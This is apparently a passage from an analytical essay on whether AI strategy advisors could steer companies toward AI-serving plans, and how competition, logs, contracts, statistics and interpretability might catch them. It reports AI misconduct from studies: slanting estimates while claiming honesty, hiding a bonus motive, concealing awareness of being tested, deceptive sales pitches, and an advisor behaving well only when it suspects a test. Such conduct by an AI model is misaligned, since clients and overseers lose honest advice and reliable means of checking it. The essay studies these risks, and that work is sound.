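Another experiment found no effect on decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without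 advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This doesn't show that people resist being steered, because the AI hardly tried to steer them. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors. It seems to have adapted to what each person wanted. A bias that appears when researchers ask a model a single question may therefore weaken in a long discussion with an executive who already has a plan.

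The two experiments together give moderate support to premise 3, that an AI advisor can get its preferred strategies adopted while humans keep the formal decision. Advice can change people's decisions, but they keep much of their own judgement, and neither experiment involved executives. The studies support premise 2, that some AI-serving strategies pass the profit test, only indirectly, because none measured a company's profits. The evidence for premise 4, that no other check reliably works, is mixed. Models rarely admitted their biases, but specific instructions removed some of them. None of the studies tests premise 1, which is about how markets behave.

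### A lean or a goal?

The argument concerns an advisor with goals of its own, but most of these results could come from something simpler, a learned bias that pushes a model's estimates in one direction regardless of the consequences. A model pursuing a goal would overestimate in some situations and underestimate in others, depending on which helped it reach that goal.

The salary estimates could distinguish a lean from a goal. Suppose a student asks what AI engineers earn, and so does a company deciding whether to hire some. A model with a lean would give both the same inflated figure, while a model with the goal of getting more people to work on AI would have reason to give the student a high figure and the company a low one. Trabelsi and colleagues asked for estimates when the model had nothing to gain from them, so their results fit a lean but provide no evidence of a goal.

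Betley and colleagues tested whether models shift their estimates to benefit a good cause. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad cause if it was below. In other runs the causes were swapped. A model that ignored the bet would favour the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often revised their estimates until the good cause would get the money, while stating in their reasoning that they were giving an honest answer.

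This looks like the pursuit of an outcome by choosing a convenient number from a plausible range, which is how a misaligned advisor would sell a cloud contract. The boss's bonus had a similar effect in the experiments by So and Imas, where the recommendation depended on who would receive the money. In both cases, however, the outcome came from the prompt, and the model pursued it within a single answer. Betley and colleagues do not claim that the models pursue these values in other contexts. Adding the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat product cut the giraffe-type bias by more than half in two of the Claude models.

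Even a model's preference for itself may not be stable. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments in which models' preferences followed the identity researchers assigned them, even when that identity was false. If one line of a prompt can change which company a model favours, its advice is unlikely to favour the same company across many clients.

To show that a model has a goal that persists across decisions, researchers would need to ask it about a range of decisions, such as staffing, a cloud contract and the size of a compliance team, without hinting at whom to favour. The advice would have to serve the same goal each time, even when that required opposite errors, such as overestimating computing use and underestimating the risk of cutting staff. The model would also have to give accurate figures when nothing was at stake, because otherwise the pattern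 could be an honest mistake. The evidence would be stronger if the model gave up a small advantage now for a larger one later, or slanted its advice less when it expected someone to check.

None of these studies found such a pattern. Betley and colleagues looked for a related behaviour, models giving slanted answers in tests of their own dangerous abilities, but could not produce it with current models. They also found that newer models were generally less biased. But their tests were small and exploratory, and a capable model that hid its goals might pass them.

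A bias toward AI can still tip many close decisions the same way, but the market has a better chance of catching it than of catching an advisor that pursues a goal. Suppose the parcel company's advisor overestimated profits more for plans that relied more on AI, by 5% for plan B and by 25% for plan C, the expensive rebuild. Plan C would then look best, at about 106 million euros against 103 million for B and 100 million for A. A company that followed this advice would actually earn 85 million while its rivals earned 92 million, and investors would want to know why. An advisor pursuing a goal would have anticipated this and settled for plan B.

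## Would competition between AI advisors remove the problem?

A second advisor might have told the parcel company about plan A, the better plan that the first advisor left out. If the company knew about both plans, the first advisor would have to justify the worse one, and could lose the client if it failed. Asking a second chatbot also costs far less than hiring a second consulting firm.

The second advisor doesn't have to be loyal to the client to be useful. If its vendor sells software for human planners, the advisor has a reason to point out that the AI planner costs more than it saves. Similarly, a buyer can learn a lot from two competing salespeople without trusting either, because each exposes the weaknesses of the other's product. If clients can leave when advice turns out badly, competition also gives vendors a reason to find and remove biases, even those that arose by accident in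 training.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines the extreme case of this reasoning in an abstract model of how humans and AI systems divide resources. Under certain conditions, competition among the AIs raises the human share until the winning AI gains nothing over its baseline. If something similar happened among advisors, competition would be a dependable check, contrary to premise 4.

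### A weighted average of the advisors' goals

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) worked out when competing misaligned advisors serve a client as well as a loyal advisor would. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' goals matches the client's.

Write *u(a, y)* for the value to the client of taking action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and *Uᵢ(a, y)* for its value to advisor *i*. The condition requires weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

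*|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε*.

The smaller ε is, the closer the match. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the average.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. A prescription that goes to one company is lost to the others, so if every relevant company has a model in the market, the biases towards sponsors cancel and the average of the models' preferences matches the doctor's goal.

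The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two company plans. Suppose plan X is worth 10 to the client and plan Y is worth 9, and each advisor values the client's result plus its own private gain.

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 10 | 9 | X |
| Advisor 1, which gains 2 from Y | 10 | 11 | Y |
| Advisor 2, which gains 2 from X | 12 | 9 | X |
| Equal average of advisors 1 and 2 | 11 | 10 | X |
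| Any average of advisors that all gain 2 from Y | 10 | 11 | Y |

The equally weighted average of advisor 1's and advisor 2's values is 1 higher than the client's value for each plan, so subtracting 1 gives an exact match. If the client were about to choose Y by mistake, advisor 2 would gain 3 by demonstrating that X is better. But if both advisors gain 2 from Y, either would lose 1 by demonstrating this, so neither has a reason to do it, and adding ten more advisors with the same preference would not help.

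Competition can therefore cancel only the biases that advisors don't share. The biases in the argument's central cases may well be shared, because many different goals could favour AI dependence, compute or weaker oversight, and models from several makers already overrate AI. A shared bias also has to be large enough to change what the advisors prefer. If both gained only 0.5 from Y, they would still prefer X.

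The condition can also be met if every developer aims at the client's goals but makes its own random errors. Collina and colleagues prove that the average of enough such advisors will be close to the client's goals. With two plans, ten possible states of the world, an allowed error of a tenth of the scale and 95% confidence, their formula requires 335 advisors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the market has only a handful of leading developers. The proof also assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero, which is false if the developers share a bias.

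### Three results and what they assume

All three main results compare the client's outcome with what a perfectly loyal advisor could have achieved. They apply in equilibrium, when no vendor could do better by changing its own advisor's behaviour while the others stayed the same.

The first result applies when the client talks to all the advisors. It assumes that a loyal advisor could lead the client to the best action given everything the two of them know. The client then loses at most 2ε compared with having that loyal advisor. This is because any vendor could switch to the loyal advisor's behaviour, but in equilibrium none would gain by it. The weighted average of the vendors' interests therefore wouldn't gain either, and since that average is nearly the same as the client's own interest, the client would gain little from the switch.

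With the shared lean in the table, the closest weighted average differs from the client's values by 1 for each plan. The guarantee is then 10 − 2 = 8, less than the client would get from plan Y.

In the second result, a loyal advisor only has to give roughly accurate estimates of each action's value. But the client must report its own estimates honestly in each round of conversation, and choose better-looking actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best-looking one. The result also assumes that each side's information becomes less useful once the other side's is known. The conversations may have to be extremely long. For two actions, an estimation error of at most a tenth of the scale, and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

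The third result is closest to how companies buy software. The client tests every advisor, picks the one that gives it the best results on average, and uses only that one. The same guarantee holds without the extra assumptions about information, because a vendor that dislikes the client's current choices can win the client over with better advice. But the client must be able to tell which advisor is best, which is the main difficulty when a plan falls short by 2% and takes years to play out.

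Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised. They assume that clients draw correct conclusions from what they hear, and that vendors find an equilibrium of a game that is hard even for computers to solve. Also, a vendor can't adjust an accidental bias in its model in response to rivals if it doesn't know the bias exists.

### Do real models meet the condition?

The researchers tested the condition by having an AI model rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would. They treated those ratings as the client's values and created 100 "advisors" by rewording the instructions. The best weighted combination of advisors had about 52% less error than the best single advisor. For film ratings, where the client's values were the average ratings of real viewers, the reduction was about 71%. Starting from six quite different characters, such as a utilitarian and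 a legal analyst, gave similar results.

In a more realistic test using survey data, combinations of nine language models matched individual Americans' answers to opinion questions better than any single model did. But the researchers fitted the combination weights using those people's own answers, so the result shows that a good combination exists, not that a client could find it. None of these tests involved company strategy or a vendor with something to sell. In the moral scenarios, one underlying model played both the client and all 100 advisors, which makes a close match easier.

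The researchers also simulated the third result with up to six advisors. The client never did worse than the theorem guarantees, and often did better. In most cases, adding a second advisor significantly improved the client's outcome, which is encouraging for a market with few vendors.

### When a second opinion changes nothing

Consulting advisors with opposite biases can fail to improve decisions. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom knows the truth but ignores the other's influence. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge would convict if told nothing, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A defendant he calls innocent is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. The judge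 decides correctly in two thirds of cases, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either side.

A prosecutor who considered the defence's strategy would prove guilt in the cases that the defence had made unclear. Competition helps because of this response, but two chatbots that are unaware of each other may never respond this way.

An advisor that does anticipate its rival could also use this knowledge against the client. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a client who treats every recommendation as an honest estimate and averages it with her own view. Suppose the parcel company's chief executive thinks 6 million euros of cloud capacity is about right, and an honest second advisor agrees. The first advisor wants her to buy 8 million. If it knows that she will consult the other advisor and give all three figures equal weight,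 it recommends 12 million, and she buys 8 million despite the second opinion, because (6 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 8.

The advisor's uncertainty about whether she will consult the rival helps her only a little. If the advisor puts the chance at 50%, the formula gives a recommendation of about 10.6 million, and she buys about 7.5 million with the second opinion or 8.3 million without it. She is better protected when the advisor cannot predict what the rival will recommend, because the advisor can offset only the part of that recommendation it expects.

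A real executive would probably ask why one advisor recommended twice as much as the other, but people do blend advice. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 participants forecast figures for an imaginary city, such as the number of grant applications. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they gave their own first estimate roughly a third of the weight. An honest advisor can use the same technique to correct a misleading rival, and in the experiment a simple version of it made people's final forecasts more accurate on average.

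Rival AI systems may also compete less than theory predicts. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), copies of GPT-4 ran five simulated firms that chose how much to produce. The four largest, with 95% of the market between them, consistently produced less than they would in the competitive equilibrium, which keeps prices up. The study tested firms rather than advisors, and all the firms ran on the same old model, but the result is a reason not to assume that separate AI systems will undercut each other.

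If a single AI system advised most companies, there would be no rival to expose it, but it might still limit how much capacity it diverts. Pinter considers one controller that directs the AI agents of many firms. This controller takes into account two effects that separate agents do not. Diverting capacity lowers the wages its firms pay, which encourages diversion, but also exposes them all to a common loss, which discourages it. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

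### Harms the client does not count

Even perfect competition serves only the goals the client has. The theorems guarantee how much value the client receives, but not which plan provides it. If the client values plans X and Y at 10 each, a loyal advisor might recommend either. A client that ends up with Y has therefore lost nothing by its own standards, and rivals couldn't win its business by objecting.

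Now suppose Y is worth 10.5 to the client because it saves on inspections, but leaks from the depots cost the neighbours 3. An advisor that recommended X would lose the client to one that recommended Y, so in this case stronger competition makes the harmful plan more likely. If the company's owners care about the neighbours, a good advisor would count the 3 as well, but competition cannot make the owners care if they don't already.

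Serving many clients creates a different conflict. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), describes two vendors who each want to inform one client but strongly prefer to keep another uninformed. If a vendor must offer the same advisor to everyone, informing its favoured client also informs the other. Both vendors may then reveal nothing, so both clients get almost no value from advisors that could have given excellent advice.

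If vendors can tailor the advisor to each client, this problem disappears. Under a version of the weighted-average condition, every client does about as well as they would with a loyal advisor that knows what all the vendors know. Vendors can do this through a company account with its own settings and history, but not through a model that anyone can download.

### Competing for approval

The theorems assume that clients reward good advice. Advisors face a different pressure when clients reward convincing advice. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this pressure in simulated markets. Two small language models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between pairs of pitches. The researchers then trained the seller models on the winning pitches. In a second version,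 the seller models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for the same model, Llama, but they come from different training methods:

| Training of the Llama model | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (by definition) | 2.28% |
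| Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Winning pitches and customers' comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The rise in deception is small and uncertain. GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation three times, and in two checks the last version scored the same as the untrained model. The effect was clearer with a second set of simulated customers, defined by traits such as age and income. Misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% and was higher in all three checks.

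Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

Similar training on social media posts raised the rate of disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% in the other model, Qwen, but lowered it from 7.78% to 5.53% in Llama. Competition for approval can therefore increase deception, though it doesn't always.

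Advising a board is very different from writing adverts, and a company has more time than a shopper to check what it is told. But a vendor that trained its advisor on clients' ratings would create similar pressure, because executives rate a plan long before its results arrive. Competition might then favor the advisor that best justifies what the chief executive already wanted to do.

### Making competition work better

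A client gains most from advisors that make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they are accurate or share characteristics. Buying from different companies may not prevent this. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also links shared failures to similarity between the processes behind the models. A client could test candidate advisors on some of its own past decisions and choose a pair that rarely went wrong in the same way.

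Second opinions are more useful for finding options than for voting on them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was hard to know which one.

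A company can benefit from a good option even if only one advisor suggests it, because people can then examine it. If each advisor has a 30% chance of finding plan A, at least one of three advisors that search independently would find it 66% of the time, but three that always overlook the same things would find it only 30% of the time.

The parcel company could ask each advisor for its own list of plans before showing it the others' lists, then ask it to criticise them. The company's finance staff would work out the profit from the most promising plans. The executives should avoid averaging the recommendations, because an advisor could sway the average by exaggerating. They should also ask for the reasons behind any large disagreement.

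Competition also works only if clients can leave, because switching costs protect slanted advice just as they protect high prices. Short contracts make leaving easier, and it also helps if the company keeps records of past forecasts and decisions outside the advisor's system, so that a new advisor can start with the same information.

A second opinion is most useful before a step that is hard to reverse, such as dismissing the planners.

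## What traces would a steered strategy leave, and could anyone read them?

Suppose the parcel company hands planning to the AI system, its human planners leave and profits rise. A year later, a shareholder wonders whether the advisor steered the company toward this for its own reasons. The shareholder needs a trace, which is any record, pattern or test result from which an outsider could infer that the advisor did so.

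Steering would probably leave traces, because companies write down a great deal. But an honest advisor that recommended the same plan would leave most of the same traces. This weakens one reply to premise 4, which is that steering on any scale must leave traces, so someone will eventually catch it.

### Prompts and chat logs

The most direct record is the conversation with the advisor, and two American court cases in 2026 turned such conversations into evidence.

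The first concerned Krafton, a South Korean games publisher that bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million in 2021. Krafton promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive in charge, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious wrongdoing such as fraud. In spring 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that the studio's next game would trigger a payment of about $192 million.

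In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) writes that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". A senior colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and might bring a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also said the payment would be difficult to cancel. But at its suggestion he set up a task force to negotiate a smaller payment or take over the studio, and ChatGPT wrote him a strategy in case the talks failed. The strategy included taking control of the studio's access to the online shop that would sell the game, preparing legal arguments, and telling fans that Krafton was protecting quality.

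Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month, then dismissed all three leaders. Will ruled that the dismissals broke the contract, reinstated the studio's chief executive, and gave the studio more time to earn the payment.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The court could still read the strategy, which he had shared with a colleague, and a workplace message in which he complained about one of the chatbot's answers. An executive who consulted an advisor alone and presented the plan as their own would leave fewer traces.

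In the second case, a criminal one, prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to work out possible defence arguments. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. American law protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers when their purpose is legal advice. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the exchanges were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was harder to decide, but he had used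 Claude on his own initiative. A separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the exchanges and the exchanges did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

This ruling came from one trial judge and concerned a publicly available chatbot. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, notes that it does not decide how a private tool, a different privacy policy or a lawyer's instruction to use AI would affect the result. A federal court in Michigan had reached a contrasting result for someone who used ChatGPT while representing themselves in a civil case. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning in *Heppner* also covers some business-grade services, and suggests that companies put lawyers in charge of any AI use in legal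 matters.

These uncertainties matter less for strategy, because a chief executive who asks whether to replace the planners is not seeking legal advice. In *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, the law firm Sidley similarly warns, based on the Krafton case, that executives' prompts may become evidence.

Outsiders can therefore sometimes obtain chat logs, but both cases began with an accusation of wrongdoing. The studio's former shareholders had up to $250 million at stake, and a grand jury was already investigating Heppner. Plan B, which hands the parcel company's planning to AI, raises profits and breaks no contract, so outsiders may never have grounds to demand the logs.

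Readers might also learn little about the advisor from the logs. In the Krafton case, the logs were damaging because they recorded what Kim wanted, and the court did not find that ChatGPT had any aim of its own. A log from the parcel company would contain a question about delivery routes and a competent answer recommending plan B. The better plan A would be missing, and a reader could not tell whether the advisor had hidden it or never found it.

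The advisor's written reasoning, if the company can see it, might settle whether the strategy was steered. In one trial that So and Imas reproduce, the model calculated that a spending cut would earn the chief executive a bonus, then did not mention the bonus in its recommendation.

A company can make its logs more useful by requiring the advisor to list every option it considered and estimate the profit from each. An auditor can later compare those estimates with what happened. The auditor can also look for contradictions, such as a low estimate of the risk of fines when the advisor recommends cutting the compliance team and a high one when it recommends selling monitoring software. An advisor that never found plan A would still pass this check.

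### Contracts and suppliers

A company's dependence on AI shows up in its software contracts, cloud commitments and severance payments. Outsiders seldom see a company's full list of suppliers, but financial regulators have started to collect such lists because many banks rely on the same few technology companies.

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information technology services. For services that support important functions, the standard form has fields for how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether the firm has an exit plan and whether it could take the work back in-house. Where the service is an AI system, the answers come close to measuring the firm's dependence on AI. In November 2025, European supervisors used the registers to designate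 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then test its resilience and report serious incidents to regulators.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the largest economies, warned in 2024 about firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers and about many firms using similar models. In 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

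Regulators designed these schemes to find out what would happen if a supplier failed. A register can show that a bank has no exit plan for its AI system, but not whether the bank skipped one to save money or because an advisor argued against it. The schemes also leave out most of the economy, including parcel companies. And if an executive consults a chatbot through a personal account, the company has no contract to register.

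Capital spending is an even weaker sign. A company that rents cloud capacity normally records the cost as an operating expense, so the parcel company's commitment might not appear in its capital spending. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relationship between large American firms' AI adoption and their capital spending relative to revenue. The surge in data-centre spending came from fewer than six firms over two years.

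### How ordinary the warning signs are

A steered company would probably use a lot of AI, but so do many others. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to score companies' AI adoption from the passages about AI in their annual reports to the American securities regulator. Scores ran from 1, for no mention of adopting AI, to 5, for AI at the core of the company's strategy and finances. Companies may exaggerate, but the law forbids materially false statements in these reports.

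| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 firms, 2025 | AI in production or deeply integrated (score 4 or 5) | 21% |
| Technology firms in the S&P 500, 2025 | The same | 62% |
| S&P 500 firms, 2025 | No mention of adopting AI (score 1) | 18% |
| All US firms, April 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees, March 2026 | AI in any business function | 35.3% |

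Only 5% of S&P 500 firms scored 4 or 5 in 2022, but high scores are becoming routine and so stand out less. The score also doesn't count executives' personal use of chatbots, and much strategic advice would reach them that way.

A warning sign that is also common among unsteered firms produces many false alarms. Suppose an advisor has steered 20 of 1,000 firms, and a sign such as a long AI contract with no exit plan appears in 80% of those 20 and 30% of the rest. An investor who sold shares in every firm with the sign would sell shares in 16 steered firms and 294 others, so the sale would be mistaken for about 95% of the firms.

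Looking for several signs at once helps if they are independent. If each has the same 80% and 30% rates, the numbers are:

| Signs a firm must show | Steered firms flagged | Other firms flagged | Share of flagged firms that are steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 294 | 5% |
| 2 | 13 | 88 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 26 | 28% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 51% |

With four signs, about half the flagged firms are steered, but the test misses 12 of the 20 steered firms. Real signs would do worse because they tend to occur together. A company that adopts AI heavily for good reasons will sign long contracts, buy cloud capacity and employ fewer people. A sign is also less useful in industries where many honest firms show it. If 62% of honest technology firms run AI in production, finding that a technology firm does so raises the estimated chance that it is steered from 2% to only 2.6%.

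A warning sign can still justify a cheap follow-up, such as asking 310 boards whether they have estimated the cost of leaving their main AI contract. The question would help the honest firms too. But to support an accusation, a sign would have to be rare among honest firms. If it appeared in 80% of steered firms and only 1% of the others, 62% of the flagged firms would be steered. Ordinary contracts and spending are unlikely to provide a sign that rare.

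### Choices reveal more than profits

Comparing many firms that share an advisor with firms that do not could also reveal a pattern, even if no single firm looks suspicious.

Profits are a poor place to look for it. Suppose steering costs a firm's shareholders 1% a year, and the yearly return on its shares has a standard deviation of 20%. After *n* years, the standard error of the average return is 20/√*n*. For the shortfall to reach twice its standard error, a *t*-statistic of 2, the firm would need

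*n = (2 × 20 / 1)² = 1,600 years.*

Even then, the test would have only about an even chance of detecting the shortfall. Reaching the 80% chance that researchers usually aim for would take about 3,100 years. Pooling results from many firms would shorten the wait, but share prices tend to move together, so each extra firm adds less information than the formula assumes.

Now suppose researchers record choices instead. Firms without the advisor pick the more AI-dependent of two options 50% of the time, and advised firms pick it 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

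*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 decisions.*

If each firm makes five such decisions a year, 77 advised firms and 77 others would provide enough decisions in one year. Steering shows up sooner in choices than in profits because the advisor influences choices directly, while profits also depend on fuel prices, the weather and other factors. When the options are almost equally profitable, steering would show up only in the choices.

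An advisor could cause a 10-point rise by steering one decision in five, if those decisions were near-ties that would otherwise have split evenly. A more cautious advisor might steer one in 25, causing a 2-point rise that would take about 9,800 decisions in each group to detect. Decisions by the same firm also tend to resemble each other, which raises the number needed. With five decisions per firm and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 385 decisions per group needed to detect a 10-point rise become about 540.

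Finding a fair comparison group is harder than collecting enough decisions. Firms that consult an AI advisor are probably already keener on AI than other firms, so they might choose the AI-dependent option 60% of the time without any steering. The parcel company could avoid this problem by following the advisor's recommendations at a randomly chosen half of its depots and letting its staff decide at the rest. Few companies would run their strategy this way, and it wouldn't work for decisions that affect the whole company.

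Model updates could also reveal steering. When a developer replaces the model behind its advisor, all its clients start getting different advice at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to their own plans. If those clients start choosing AI more often and other developers' clients do not, the new model is a likely cause. This method would miss a bias that the old and new models share.

Comparing the clients of different advisors has the same weakness. In the salary tests by Trabelsi and colleagues, every model leaned towards AI jobs, by 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points. Comparing two of those models would show only the difference between their biases. To measure the whole bias, researchers would need firms that take no AI advice, which may become rare.

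Outsiders also usually see only the option a firm chose, not the ones it rejected. The vendor may have records of conversations with thousands of clients, and could count how often its model recommends the AI-dependent option. This count would be a valuable check for a goal that arose by accident in training. But a vendor that had deliberately built in the bias would not want to publish the count, and clients may object to anyone analysing their confidential plans.

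Even a clear difference between the groups would have an innocent explanation if AI really was the better choice for the advised firms.

### Keeping the merits fixed

A controlled test can rule out that explanation by changing only who benefits from a proposal, as So and Imas did with executives' bonuses.

The parcel company could do this with offers for software. It would collect several hundred past or invented purchasing decisions and choose at random whether the advisor's own developer or an unrelated company makes the main offer, keeping the price, performance and contract terms the same. If the advisor recommends the offer more often when its developer makes it, the difference cannot come from the merits of the offer or from the kind of company that asked. About 770 decisions, half in each version, would usually reveal a 10-percentage-point difference, and a model could answer them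 all in an afternoon. The decisions must differ, because asking about one contract 770 times would show only how the advisor treats that contract.

This kind of test could give a much clearer signal than any contract or register, and a company can run it before buying the advisor, without a court order. But the tester has to guess who might benefit. A test that swaps suppliers would miss an advisor that favours AI regardless of who makes it.

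A general preference for AI is harder to isolate because replacing people with software also changes the merits of the strategy. The company could state that the human team and the AI system cost the same, make the same number of errors and can be replaced with the same notice. An advisor might still reasonably doubt that the figures for one of them would prove accurate.

The company could also test whether the advisor misses some kinds of options more than others. Its staff would collect old problems for which they know two equally profitable solutions, one that relies on AI and one that relies on people. The advisor would get the original data but not the solutions. If it found 60% of the AI solutions and 50% of the human ones across 385 problems, its search would appear to lean towards AI. It might simply be better informed about software than about running depots, but the company would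 still learn where its own staff should look harder.

Few companies have 385 well-documented problems of this kind. An industry association or a large consulting firm might be able to assemble them. It would have to keep them private so that developers could not train models on the answers.

### Looking inside the model

These tests work only if the advisor treats them like real requests. An advisor with a simple bias has no reason to do otherwise. One that pursues a goal might give impartial advice whenever it suspects a test, and AI models increasingly recognise tests. Using a company's own untidy documents should make a test harder to spot, but nobody can be sure the advisor hasn't spotted it.

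Reading a model's written reasoning has been one way to check for steering. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that others can catch it doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. They studied agents that carry out tasks, where a monitor can at least review each action, but an advisor's only action may be to write a sensible report.

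Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool, developed at Anthropic, that puts activations into words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

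Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

A similar tool might show that the parcel company's advisor had considered plan A and left it out, which no chat log or contract could reveal. But the training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being faithful, so a plausible description can be wrong. This is partly why the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Investigators can also find a hidden goal more easily in an exercise where they have been told something is wrong.

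In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December 2026 that Anthropic already monitors its models in use with tools that translate their internal activity into text. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely, but this proved difficult, and it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

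Lindsey also explains why the work has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, the text of a conversation will show less of the reasoning behind the advice.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues write that their team at Google DeepMind also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* addresses the common argument that a deceptive AI can easily say the right things but would struggle to fake its internal activity. The essay grants that the argument is compelling, but objects that it holds other methods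 to a strict standard that it doesn't apply to interpretability.

A client would also need access to the model's internal workings to examine its activations. Anthropic has released its tool for some popular open models, which anyone can download, but a company that uses a closed model must rely on the developer or an examiner the developer lets in. Developers tend to investigate after something has visibly gone wrong, such as an attack on a real computer system, and a profitable strategy would give them no such incident.

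### Crypto AG, a profitable firm with hidden owners

People have occasionally read the traces correctly and still failed to stop whoever was secretly in control. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to the governments of more than 120 countries over the decades. In February 2020, Greg Miller of *The Washington Post*, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, revealed that the American CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages.

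The two agencies split the profits from the business. Its sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, so a profit test would have revealed nothing wrong.

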